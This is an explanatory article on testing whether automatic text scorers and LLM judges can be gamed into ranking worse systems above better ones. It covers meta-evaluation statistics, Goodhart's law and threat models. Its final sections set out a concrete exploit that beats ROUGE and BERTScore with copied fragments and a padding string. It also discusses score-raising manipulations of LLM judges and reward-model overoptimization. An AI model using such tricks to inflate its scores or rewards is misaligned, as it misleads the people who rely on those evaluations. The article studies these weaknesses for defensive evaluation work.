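# System-level robustness of automatic text scorers and how to test it

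## What automatic text scorers are and how they rank systems

An automatic text scorer is a procedure that gives a piece of writing a number, or picks the better of two, without a person reading them. Some scorers grade student essays. Most grade the output of programs that translate, summarise, caption images or hold conversations, and researchers usually call these scorers metrics. Developers use them to choose which of several text-generating systems to build on, so a scorer that ranks a worse system first leads them to build on the wrong one. A scorer has system-level robustness when no clearly worse system gets a higher average score than a better one.

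### Why developers use scorers, and for what

The alternative is to pay people to read. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), who introduced the best-known translation scorer in *BLEU*, objected that human evaluation of translations could take months and required labour that could not be reused. Such a delay is little help to someone who wants to know whether yesterday's change to a program improved it. Cost is still the main obstacle. Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, call professional annotation the most reliable option but say that researchers rarely use it because they cannot afford it at scale.

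Automatic scores can reduce the number of human judgments needed for an unbiased estimate of quality, but only slightly. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used them to cut the cost of evaluation by 7 to 13 percent on summarisation and question answering, and proved that no other unbiased estimator could cut it further. To save much more, a developer needs to improve the scorer, find a better way of questioning the human raters, or accept the scorer's bias.

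Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, say a few old scorers remain in use partly because they are easy to use and partly because researchers expect to see them in papers. Mu and Lim (2022), citing an earlier survey in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, report that more than 90 percent of work on neural text generation uses automatic scores as its main evidence, and about half offers no other kind.

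The most visible use of automatic scorers is comparing finished systems. Their scores appear in the results tables of papers, and people also use them to decide which systems to look at. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest between translation systems and another between the scorers that grade them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers used automatic scores to help choose translation systems for human evaluation. Several systems that wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script got through because the automatic filter had flagged no major problem. Some of these produced Serbian in Latin letters where the task called for Cyrillic.

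Developers also use scores earlier, when building systems and choosing their outputs. A training run saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and the developer typically keeps the one that scores best on a reserved set of texts. Developers can also filter training data by removing examples that score badly. In re-ranking, the system generates several candidate outputs for one input and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a training method that adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward, the score can be the reward. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists data filtering and reinforcement learning among the jobs developers now give to language models acting as graders.

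These uses differ in how much the scorer influences the texts. A comparison at the end of a project leaves the texts unchanged, but filtering, re-ranking and rewards shift a system's output toward texts that score higher, including those that score higher only because of the scorer's errors.

### The families of scorers

Word-overlap scorers measure how much of the generated text's wording also appears in a reference, usually a model answer written by a person. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of precision over several values of n and penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual scorer for summaries, counts shared n-grams or, in the variant called ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps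 allowed. METEOR aligns the two texts word by word, accepts shared stems and synonyms as matches, and gives more credit when the matches form long unbroken stretches. Mu and Lim point out that researchers first used ROUGE to judge sentences copied whole from a document, which were already grammatical. Summarisers now compose their own sentences, so the grammar is no longer guaranteed, but ROUGE is still in use.

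BERTScore compares a text with a reference by similarity of meaning instead of exact word matches. A neural language model called BERT, or a relative of it, turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore matches each token with the token in the other text that has the most similar embedding, then combines the similarities into one score. A text that says "sitting" can therefore get credit when the reference says "sat". BERTScore still needs a reference, and it is not trained on human ratings.

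The developers of BLEURT, COMET and MetricX take a pretrained language model and train it further on texts that people have graded, until it predicts the grade. BLEURT compares the output with a reference, while COMET also uses the source text. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues describe MetricX-25, which starts from Google's open-weights model Gemma 3 and is trained on public WMT data. Some learned scorers don't need a reference. COMETKiwi, for example, uses only the source and the translation, an approach known as quality estimation. Relying on the source text is a problem when the source is speech. Cettolo and colleagues used machine transcripts instead, which worked better than translating the reference back into the source language as long as the transcripts' word error rate stayed below 20 percent.

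An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a text or choose the better of two. Al Masoud and colleagues distinguish pointwise judging, where the model grades one text on its own, from pairwise judging, which covers two texts, and listwise judging, which covers more. The prompt may contain criteria, worked examples or a reference. The reference is optional, and all twelve general-purpose models that the organisers tried in the 2025 WMT contest judged without one. Cettolo and colleagues note that large models are expensive and that a company can change a closed model over time, so later users may be unable to reproduce earlier scores.

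Essay graders are older than any of these; Mu and Lim say the task is fifty years old. They grade grammar, cohesion and relevance, usually without a reference, since an essay question has no single right answer. Short-answer graders decide whether a brief reply is correct, commonly by comparing it with a model answer. Both kinds score students' writing, and they have the same problem as the other scorers, since a student can also write for the score.

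### ROUGE worked by hand

ROUGE is simple enough to compute on paper. Write $b_N(s)$ for the bag of N-grams in a text $s$, a bag being a set that keeps count of repeats. With $s$ for the generated text and $r$ for the reference, the version of ROUGE-N that Mu and Lim give is

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{2\,|b_N(s)\cap b_N(r)|}{|b_N(s)|+|b_N(r)|}$$

The numerator is twice the number of shared N-grams, and the denominator is the total number of N-grams in the two texts. This fraction is the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the output's N-grams found in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's N-grams found in the output). The F-score ranges from 0 to 1.

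If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the mat the cat on", all five words of the output occur in the six-word reference, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 5 / (5 + 6) = 10/11, or 0.91. For ROUGE-2, the output has four pairs of adjacent words and the reference has five. They share two, "the mat" and "the cat", so ROUGE-2 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 5) = 4/9, or 0.44.

The sentence "a cat was sitting on a rug" is a sound paraphrase, but only two of its seven words, "cat" and "on", match the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 2 / (7 + 6) = 4/13, or 0.31. No pair of adjacent words matches, so its ROUGE-2 is 0. ROUGE-L also ranks the scramble above the paraphrase. The scramble shares the sequence "the cat on" with the reference and gets 6/11, or 0.55, while the paraphrase gets 4/13.

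So three variants of ROUGE score a scrambled string that is not a sentence above a sentence that means nearly the same as the reference. ROUGE-2 halves the scrambled string's score for its word order, but it gives no credit for synonyms. Few users of ROUGE would be surprised by this. The usual defence is that nobody should trust the scorer on a single text, and that its errors average out over a large test set.

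### From single texts to systems

Segment-level scoring rates one segment, which can be a sentence, paragraph or summary. To get a system-level score, the developer runs the system on every input in a test set and averages the segment scores. The system with the higher average ranks higher. BLEU is a partial exception, because its standard calculation does not average segment scores.

Researchers check whether such a ranking is reliable by evaluating the scorer itself, which is called meta-evaluation. They collect outputs from several systems, have people rate them, rank the systems once by human ratings and once by the scorer, and measure how well the rankings agree. The simplest measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Five systems make ten pairs; if the rankings agree on eight of them, accuracy is 0.8. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation,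 subtracts the disagreements from the agreements before dividing by the number of pairs, so the same result gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The preferred measure in recent contests is soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for the statistical confidence in each difference. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, the counterpart contest for spoken language, uses soft pairwise accuracy at the system level and a form of Kendall's tau at the segment level.

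Lavie and colleagues compared 48 scorers in this way on 16 language pairs, using output from around 20 translation systems for each pair. The table gives averages for some of the scorers over the 14 pairs that had references. The system-level column shows soft pairwise accuracy. The segment-level column shows how often each scorer agreed with human raters on translations of the same source segment.

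| Scorer | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as LLM judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | no | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The last row, Sentinel-src, is a control. It predicts quality from the source text alone, so it cannot distinguish between systems, and its 0.509 is roughly the score to expect on this measure without that ability. COMETKiwi-22 did hardly better. GPT-4.1 came first at the system level but in the eighteenth rank group at the segment level, so a scorer that is reliable at one level may not be reliable at the other.

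BLEU's place above COMET and MetricX was unexpected, since the trained scorers had won in earlier years. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain it, and going back to plain pairwise accuracy changed almost nothing. They suggest that harder and longer source texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages may have contributed. A scorer's agreement with people evidently depends a good deal on which systems and texts the organisers collected. WMT (2026) has since opened a new edition of the contest under a revised structure.

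### What averaging can and cannot remove

The case for trusting system-level scores rests on averaging, and a little algebra shows how far it goes. Suppose the score of system A on segment $i$ is

$$s_{A,i} = q_{A,i} + b_A + \varepsilon_{A,i}$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $\varepsilon$ is a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative, and $b_A$ is an error that recurs on every output of that system. Averaged over $n$ segments, independent random errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The term $b_A$ does not shrink. If the scorer is equally generous to every system, no harm follows, because the same amount drops out when one subtracts B's average from A's. Only the difference $b_A - b_B$ distorts the ranking.

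Suppose A is truly 2 points worse than B, the scorer's bias raises A's score by 3 points relative to B's, and the random error on each segment score has a standard deviation of 10. With 10 segments, the scorer wrongly ranks A above B about 59 percent of the time. Increasing the test set to 1,000 segments raises this to about 99 percent.

Averaging over more documents reduces random error in systems' scores. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) redrew test documents at random a thousand times and recalculated the scores each time. Scoring the whole test set, instead of only the small part that people had rated, cut the variance by around 99 percent for all three scorers on both datasets, and the rankings barely changed between draws. A stable ranking can still be wrong, so *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system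 level* (2021) splits a scorer's ranking errors into noise in the human ratings, variance from the finite test set, and bias. Bias is the error that would remain with perfect human ratings and unlimited test data.

Lavie and colleagues report that a difference of 0.87 BLEU between two translation systems gives 80 percent confidence that the BLEU difference is statistically significant. But the difference must be 3.0 BLEU to give the same confidence that human raters would find a significant difference.

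Errors that favour particular systems occur in ordinary data. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) converted scores to the human rating scale and measured how far each scorer misjudged each system in the WMT contest of 2023. The misjudgments differed from system to system, and a check on subsets of a single system's ratings confirmed that the differences were systematic. This evidence comes from only one contest. Differences between languages can cause a similar distortion. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine scorers and found that the same quality could earn different scores in different languages, so that an average across languages departed from human judgment.

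In an older experiment, Caglayan and colleagues took five human captions for each of 5,000 photographs, scored each person's caption against the other four, and then scored a captioning model in the same way. The human captions averaged 19.5 BLEU and the model 30.3. METEOR, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a scorer designed for captions also put the model ahead. Unless the model described photographs better than people, all five scorers ranked them in the wrong order, probably because a model sticks to common phrasings that are likely to appear in at least one reference.

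Mu and Lim suggest that researchers have trusted system-level scores because they believe few systems can consistently produce poor text that scores well. A larger test set cannot support this belief, because a developer can build a system that exploits word overlap on every input, and the scorer will then overrate all of that system's outputs.

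## Deciding what the scorer must withstand

Nobody can test whether a scorer is robust without first saying what would count as a failure. Mu and Lim put the condition in one line. Suppose a system $\sigma$ turns a document $a$ into a summary, and a scorer $\gamma$ compares the summary with a reference $s_{\text{ref}}$. The scorer fails if

$$\gamma(\sigma_{\text{far worse}}(a),\, s_{\text{ref}}) > \gamma(\sigma_{\text{better}}(a),\, s_{\text{ref}})$$

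The inequality means that a far worse system outscores a better one. Mu and Lim state it for a single document but test it on averages over 11,490 news articles.

The tester still has to decide what "far worse" and "better" mean. Mu and Lim use output that nobody would accept as a summary, such as broken sentences, so they need no human raters to confirm that it is bad. In subtler tests, where the output is fluent but untrue or comes from a system trained to raise its ROUGE score, people have to read the output before the tester can call it worse.

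Mu and Lim set the threshold for "better" using the scores of six summarisers that had held the best published results at some point in the previous five years. On a scale of 0 to 100, the six ranged from 39.53 to 46.67 on ROUGE-1 and from 86.44 to 88.85 on BERTScore. A useless system that scores within those ranges would look like a serious competitor in a results table. Mu and Lim do not say whether it must beat all six or only one. Read literally, their inequality is satisfied by beating one, so a scorer already fails if it rates the useless system above the weakest summariser. Rating it above the strongest is a worse failure, because the useless system would then top the table, as theirs did on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. A tester should choose between these thresholds before running anything.

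### Statistical and strategic alignment

The inequality defines a failure but gives no method for finding one. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two properties that a tester can check separately. A scorer has statistical alignment if its scores correlate with human ratings on ordinary, unaltered outputs. It has strategic alignment if nobody can gain by altering a text without adding information relevant to the task.

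Xu and colleagues test strategic alignment with two kinds of change. A degradation removes relevant information, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and should lower the average score. A manipulation adds no relevant information but may make the text look better, for instance through filler or a more confident tone, and should not raise the average score. A scorer passes a degradation test only if the fall is statistically significant, but it passes a manipulation test if they find no significant rise. Manipulation tests are therefore easier to pass by accident, since a small or noisy test can miss a real rise.

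Strategic alignment and Mu and Lim's condition can lead to different conclusions about the same scorer. A manipulation that raises a system's average by half a point violates strategic alignment, but it changes no ranking if the next system is three points ahead. If the top systems are 0.2 points apart, the same increase decides the winner. A scorer can also pass every manipulation test and still overrate a useless system, because that system's output may not be an altered version of a good text.

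A scorer can have statistical alignment without strategic alignment. Of the scorers that Xu and colleagues tried, LLM judges agreed best with human ratings, yet manipulations often raised their scores. The reverse also happens. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) work with proper scoring rules, under which people get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe. They point out that a proper rule can still match human preferences about text poorly, so they search for the proper rule closest to a reference score, such as an instructor's. In an extreme case, a scorer that gives every text 5 out of 10 can't be manipulated but is useless. A degradation test reveals the problem, because the score stays at 5 however much information the tester removes.

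### Why a high correlation is not enough

Developers usually justify a scorer by citing its correlation with human ratings. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes that most scorers were first validated this way on one specific task, and that later studies often found no correlation or got inconsistent results. Even if later studies confirmed a high correlation, it would describe only the systems in those studies.

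A small example shows the problem. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings of the same $n$ systems:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of system $i$. If people and the scorer put five systems in the same order, every difference is zero and $\rho$ is 1.0. Now add a sixth system that people rank last and the scorer ranks first. Each of the original five slips one place in the scorer's ranking, and the newcomer's two ranks differ by five. The squared differences sum to 5 × 1 + 25 = 30, so $\rho$ is 1 − 180/210, or 0.14. The scorer itself is the same as before. The weakness was there when the correlation was 1.0, but none of the five systems exposed it.

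In a large contest, the coefficient can be high despite this failure, even when the bad system is included. If people rank the bad system last and the scorer ranks it first, but they agree on the order of all the others, $\rho$ is $1 - 6/(n+1)$, where $n$ includes the bad system. That is 0.73 with 21 systems and 0.94 with 101. A reader would probably consider 0.94 excellent.

Something similar has happened with real translation systems. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) recalculated results from the 2019 WMT contest with and without outliers, meaning systems whose human ratings were far from the median. They used Pearson's correlation, which one extreme system can change a lot because it uses scores instead of ranks. The table shows three of their language pairs. ESIM is a trained scorer, and YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference.

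| Language pair | Systems: all / without outliers | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 / 20 | 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.92 / −0.01 |
| English–Russian | 12 / 11 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.99 | −0.77 / 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 / 10 | 0.83 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.99 | −0.57 / 0.82 |

For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, which alone lowered its correlation with human ratings from 0.13 to −0.77. For English–German, it correctly gave the most extreme system a low score, which made its correlation look strong. Without the two outliers, its scores had no relation to human ratings.

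Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers when an easy case inflates the correlation. They identify outliers from the human ratings alone, because a system that stands out only when ratings and scores are taken together may reveal an error by the scorer. When a scorer has overrated the outlier, they advise against reporting only the correlation without it, and a robustness test is meant to find such overrated systems. The Gujarati–English row shows how much trimming can hide, since removing the outlier raises YiSi-2's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82.

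The choice of systems can also favour one kind of scorer over another. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that the standard WMT comparison favours scorers that weigh adequacy (how well a translation keeps the meaning of the source) more heavily than fluency. The study added synthetic translation systems to correct the imbalance. Without such a correction, people who develop scorers to do well in the comparison will build the same preference into them.

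### When ordinary systems are good evidence

People who defend scorers usually argue that few systems consistently write poor text that scores well, so they would dismiss the sixth system above as artificial. Mu and Lim partly agree. They think the weaknesses they found do not make existing summarisers any less useful, because most were trained to give the reference summaries high probability and were not trained on the score.

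This defence is an empirical claim about which systems exist, and it is reasonable when nobody has used the score to shape the outputs. Suppose a researcher compares five finished systems once, with a scorer that none of their developers used. If the systems resemble those in earlier studies, the correlations from those studies are fair evidence. They are not a guarantee, because a scorer can happen to favour the way one system writes.

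The defence fails once the scorer has influenced the outputs. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) writes the ordinary score as $M(x, h(x), r)$, where $x$ is the input, $h(x)$ the system's output and $r$ the reference. If the developer used a scorer $M'$ to filter training data, tune the system or choose among candidate outputs, the score becomes $M(x, h(x; M'), r)$. The paper calls this metric interference when $M'$ is the same as $M$ or related to it. The outputs now depend partly on the scorer's errors, so a correlation calculated on outputs that did not depend on the scorer no longer applies.

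Testing on ordinary outputs is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure. Someone deliberately searching for it might find it quickly, and could then use it on every input.

### Choosing how much pressure to assume

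The tester has to decide how much pressure people will put on the score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control, a problem now known as Goodhart's law. For a text scorer, this pressure can usefully be divided into three levels: accidental bias, repeated selection during development, and deliberate gaming.

At the lowest level, no one is trying to raise the score, but some systems have a feature that the scorer happens to reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to predict human preferences, gives the example of answer length. If informative answers also tend to be long, a scorer may learn to treat length as a sign of quality and so overrate wordy systems. To test for this level alone, a tester can compare ordinary systems' scores with human ratings and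 check the effect of features such as length.

A developer who tries many versions of a system and keeps whichever scores best puts pressure on the scorer, even without intending to cheat. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model, $M = G + \xi$, in which the measured score $M$ is the true quality $G$ plus an error $\xi$. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point across versions. The best-scoring of 20 versions will on average score about 2.6 points above the mean, but only half of that, about 1.3 points, will be real improvement.

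This fairly mild result depends on large errors being very rare. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true quality has, then in the same analysis score and quality correlate negatively among the highest scores. Harder selection can then make the chosen system worse. The search may also reach texts unlike any on which people checked the scorer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. A tester who expects repeated selection therefore needs to test outputs selected for high scores, since a sample of typical outputs will not contain the extreme cases.

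Deliberate gaming means someone looks for the scorer's weaknesses and builds a system to exploit them. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists this as the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Results obtained under milder pressure may not apply to deliberate gaming. The findings in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were not expected to cover active manipulation, because the models of 2022 were too weak to attempt it. Xu and colleagues concede a similar limit in their tests, which use a fixed list of changes, and recommend adding an adversary who searches for new ones.

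The right level depends on who gains from a high score. A team comparing its own prototypes can usually assume only repeated selection, because it has little reason to deceive itself. Organisers of public leaderboards, and schools that use an essay grader for marks that count, should assume deliberate gaming. Testing at the highest level takes more work but also covers some accidents. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a capable adversary tries hard to break a system and fails, unplanned variation is unlikely to break it. For scorers, this argument applies only to gross failures. A scorer that never gives a useless system a high score may still be slightly biased towards one of two good systems, and only a comparison with human ratings will reveal that bias.

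### Specifying what the gamer knows and can do

Security researchers write such assumptions down in a threat model, a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues say that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They add that an exploit needing more access than the threat model allows may be important, but does not refute the claim.

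An adversary of a scorer aims to get a higher average score than a named better system. Research on image classifiers usually restricts the adversary to small changes in a picture, so that its true label stays the same, but a person who submits texts to a scorer may write anything. The limits that matter are practical, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the number of queries, the available computing power and the time allowed.

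The usual labels for how much an attacker knows come from security. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes white-box attacks as those where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In black-box attacks, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send it queries and see the results. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, the numbers a model learned in training.

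The formula for ROUGE is public, so everyone who games it has white-box knowledge, and Mu and Lim remark that even a novice developer understands how it counts overlap. If a learned scorer's weights can be downloaded, the gamer can run it privately and try as many texts as the budget allows. A closed LLM judge may allow only queries, and a contest may allow only a few submissions. The tester must also say whether the gamer has the test inputs and the references. Participants who run the system on their own computer need the inputs, but anyone who also has the references can copy them and get a perfect overlap score.

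Carlini and colleagues recommend Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should remain secure even when everything about it is public except a small secret, such as a key. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. A new random sample of test inputs, drawn after the systems are final, nearly meets both conditions. A judge's hidden prompt is easy to replace, but someone with enough queries may learn what it rewards.

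A scorer that withstands white-box gaming also withstands black-box gaming, but the reverse is not necessarily true. White-box tests are therefore the safer default. They can overstate the danger when gamers have only a few queries, so a tester may reasonably assume less knowledge, as long as they state that assumption. If the organisers screen submissions, the tester should assume that the gamer knows about the screening. Carlini and colleagues regard a test against someone who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum.

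### Universal and input-specific exploits

An exploit is universal if it works on any input, and input-specific if the gamer has to find a new one for each input. The simplest universal exploit is a single text that scores well whatever the input is. A constant-answer system can return this text for every document without reading it. An input-specific exploit might change a few words in one essay until its grade rises, but the same changes may not raise the grade of the next essay.

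Mu and Lim consider universal exploits more threatening and more informative, because they reveal general patterns in what the scorer rewards. A universal exploit need not use the same text for every input. Their ROUGE exploit uses one automatic procedure to produce different broken sentences for each article, so it is universal in the sense that matters for ranking systems.

An exploit raises a system's score by its average effect across the test set. If it adds 20 points on 5 percent of inputs and nothing on the rest, the system gains only 1 point. Running a separate search on each input can raise the score more if the gamer has the resources to cover the test set, so the requirement should include the gamer's budget.

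A complete requirement for a summary scorer might read: "No system that returns broken sentences may have a higher average score than the weakest of six named summarisers on this test set, even if its builder knows the scoring formula and has the articles but not the references." Another person could test a scorer against this requirement and show that it fails.

### Accuracy, consistency and contamination

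Several other problems can look like low robustness, and they need different remedies. One is low accuracy, where accuracy means agreement with human ratings on ordinary texts, which Xu and colleagues call statistical alignment. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight LLM judges, measures the validity of judgments by accuracy and correlation. It measures robustness to bias separately, for instance by swapping the order of two answers to see whether the verdict changes.

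Run-to-run consistency means that a scorer gives the same text the same score each time. ROUGE is perfectly consistent and gives the scrambled sentence about the cat on the mat 0.91 on every run. An LLM judge's scores may vary from run to run, but random variation averages out and is a problem mainly when a developer scores many versions once each and keeps the one with the highest score. Rescoring that version removes most of the luck, whereas an exploit still gets a high score when rescored.

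Sensitivity to harmless changes lies between inconsistency and low robustness. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan et al., 2026) tested four LLM judges on four benchmarks and found none uniformly reliable. In early experiments, simple changes in formatting, wording or length affected how accurately the judges assessed another model's work. If such changes move scores unpredictably, the judge is unreliable but hard to exploit, but if one format reliably raises the score, anyone can use that format to get a higher score.

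Contamination is a fault in the test data or in how a system used it. A system trained on the test inputs and references can reproduce good answers from memory. Those answers may deserve their high scores, but the system's average score overstates how well it will do on new inputs. To tell contamination from a universal exploit, the tester can collect new inputs and references that no system was trained on. A contaminated system loses its advantage on the new data, while a system built on a universal exploit keeps it.

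## Submitting systems that do no useful work

The easiest way to test a scorer is to build a system that plainly does nothing useful, run it on the whole test set, and compare its average score with those of real systems. The scorer fails if the useless system outscores a real one. Worthless outputs need no human ratings, so the test requires only running the scorer.

### Choosing the useless systems

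A tester can make four useless systems from material already at hand.

| Useless system | What it returns | What a high score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing | The scorer treats silence as a correct answer |
| Constant-answer | The same text for every input | The score hardly depends on the input |
| Shuffled | A real system's words in random order | The scorer ignores grammar and word order |
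| Swapped | A real system's output for a different input | The scorer rewards good style without checking the content |

Empty output is worth testing because it has beaten a real system. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task in several steps) that converts database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. An empty conversion outscored the agent on every headline metric published up to then. One metric compared the behaviour of the converted code with that of the original and counted two empty results as a perfect match, scoring 1.0. The original code returned nothing for 11 of the first 20 test pieces, so an empty conversion was guaranteed an average of at least 0.55 on them.

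*Beyond Leaderboards* turns this experience into a rule. Write $f$ for the metric, $a_{\varnothing}$ for a system that does nothing and $a_{\text{ref}}$ for a real system. The metric may serve as a headline figure only if

$$f(a_{\varnothing}) + \varepsilon \le f(a_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \varepsilon > 0$$

The rule also forbids developers from tuning a system on any metric that fails. It reverses Mu and Lim's failure condition and adds a margin $\varepsilon$. The margin only has to be positive, but it is better to make it at least as large as the usual gap between neighbouring systems in a results table. A scorer that rates a real system barely above one that does no useful work is unlikely to be much help in choosing between two real systems.

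Even a sound scorer gives an empty system points on tasks where the right answer is to do nothing. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that stops at once passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6.0 percent of the retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In one airline task, the customer wants a refund on a nonrefundable ticket, and the scorer checks only that the database has not changed, without checking whether the agent told the customer anything. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran an empty submission through the official scorer and found a slightly lower retail result, 5 of 115 tasks. Anyone who reads that an agent passes 45 percent of the airline tasks needs to know that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent.

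The same run can also check that a perfect answer gets full marks. *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse microscope images, does this by scoring each task's correct solution as if an agent had submitted it. It also scores two worthless submissions on every task. One is an empty folder, and the other contains only a report describing a complete analysis, with no results. A test of a text scorer needs something like the second submission too, because an answer that merely describes a good answer is harder to reject than an empty one, particularly for an LLM judge.

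Testing ROUGE-1, a common scorer, on a shuffled system takes no experiment, because shuffling a summary leaves its bag of words unchanged and so gives it exactly the same score as the original. SimCLS, the strongest of Mu and Lim's six summarisers, averages 46.67 on ROUGE-1, and the next best, BART, averages 44.16. If the words in every SimCLS summary were shuffled, the system would still average 46.67 and beat BART by 2.51 points. Scorers that take account of word order do need the experiment, since nobody can work out the result from the formula alone.

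The swapped system is the most subtle of the four. Its outputs have the fluency, length and style of a real system's, but no connection with the input. Suppose a system averages 80 and its own swapped outputs average 76. Then only 4 of the 80 points depend on whether the text fits its input, and a system that writes fluent but unrelated text would score almost as well as one that reads the documents. The tester should check that the swapped inputs are about different things, because two news articles on the same cricket match could share a passable summary.

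### Fragments that beat the best summarisers

These four systems are naive, in that their builders make no effort to score well. Mu and Lim built a system that is designed to score well but produces nothing a reader would accept. They say they were the first to attack summary scorers in this way. They used CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles whose published highlights serve as reference summaries. It has 287,226 article-summary pairs for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing. For each article, their system returns two pieces of worthless text, one after the other.

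The first piece consists of fragments of the article. RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT with about 124 million parameters, learned from the training pairs to predict whether each word of an article appears in the reference zero, one or two times. About three quarters of the words in a reference also occur in its article, so good predictions cover most of it. A simple rule then copies the longest unbroken run of chosen words from the article, crosses those words off, and repeats until no run of three or more words is left. Training took less than 14 hours on a single graphics processor, and producing the fragments for all 11,490 test articles took another 20 minutes.

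One of the articles is about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen. The fragments start with a nearly complete sentence and then become incoherent: "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The. Former England star Andrew." SimCLS produced four readable sentences about the same article, but the fragments scored higher on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore.

The second piece is a long string of characters that are neither letters nor digits. A black-box search found it by making random changes to a string and keeping the versions with the highest BERTScore against a reference from the training set. The search then moved on to whichever reference the string scored lowest against, and after about five rounds the string scored well against almost any natural sentence.

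Joining the two pieces works because ROUGE and BERTScore process text differently. ROUGE ignores characters other than letters and digits, so it skips the string and counts only the fragments. BERT can process at most 512 tokens, so if the string comes first and fills that limit, BERTScore leaves out the fragments. The two scores then depend on different parts of the submission, so agreement between them is weak evidence of the submission's quality.

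The table compares two versions of the useless system with the six summarisers. The versions differ only in the shortest run of words that the rule will copy.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| Bottom-Up | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 34.2 | 87.71 |
| PNBERT | 42.69 | 19.60 | 38.85 | 41.2 | 87.73 |
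| T5 | 43.52 | 21.55 | 40.69 | 38.6 | 88.66 |
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Useless, runs of three or more | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
| Useless, runs of two or more | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

All five scorers fail if the useless system only has to beat the weakest of the six summarisers, the pointer-generator, because both versions of the system do so in every column. If it has to beat the strongest, SimCLS, only ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fail. The version that uses runs of three words or more leads SimCLS by 0.04 points on ROUGE-1 and 0.02 on ROUGE-L, which is practically a tie, while the version that uses runs of two leads by 1.51 and 1.81.

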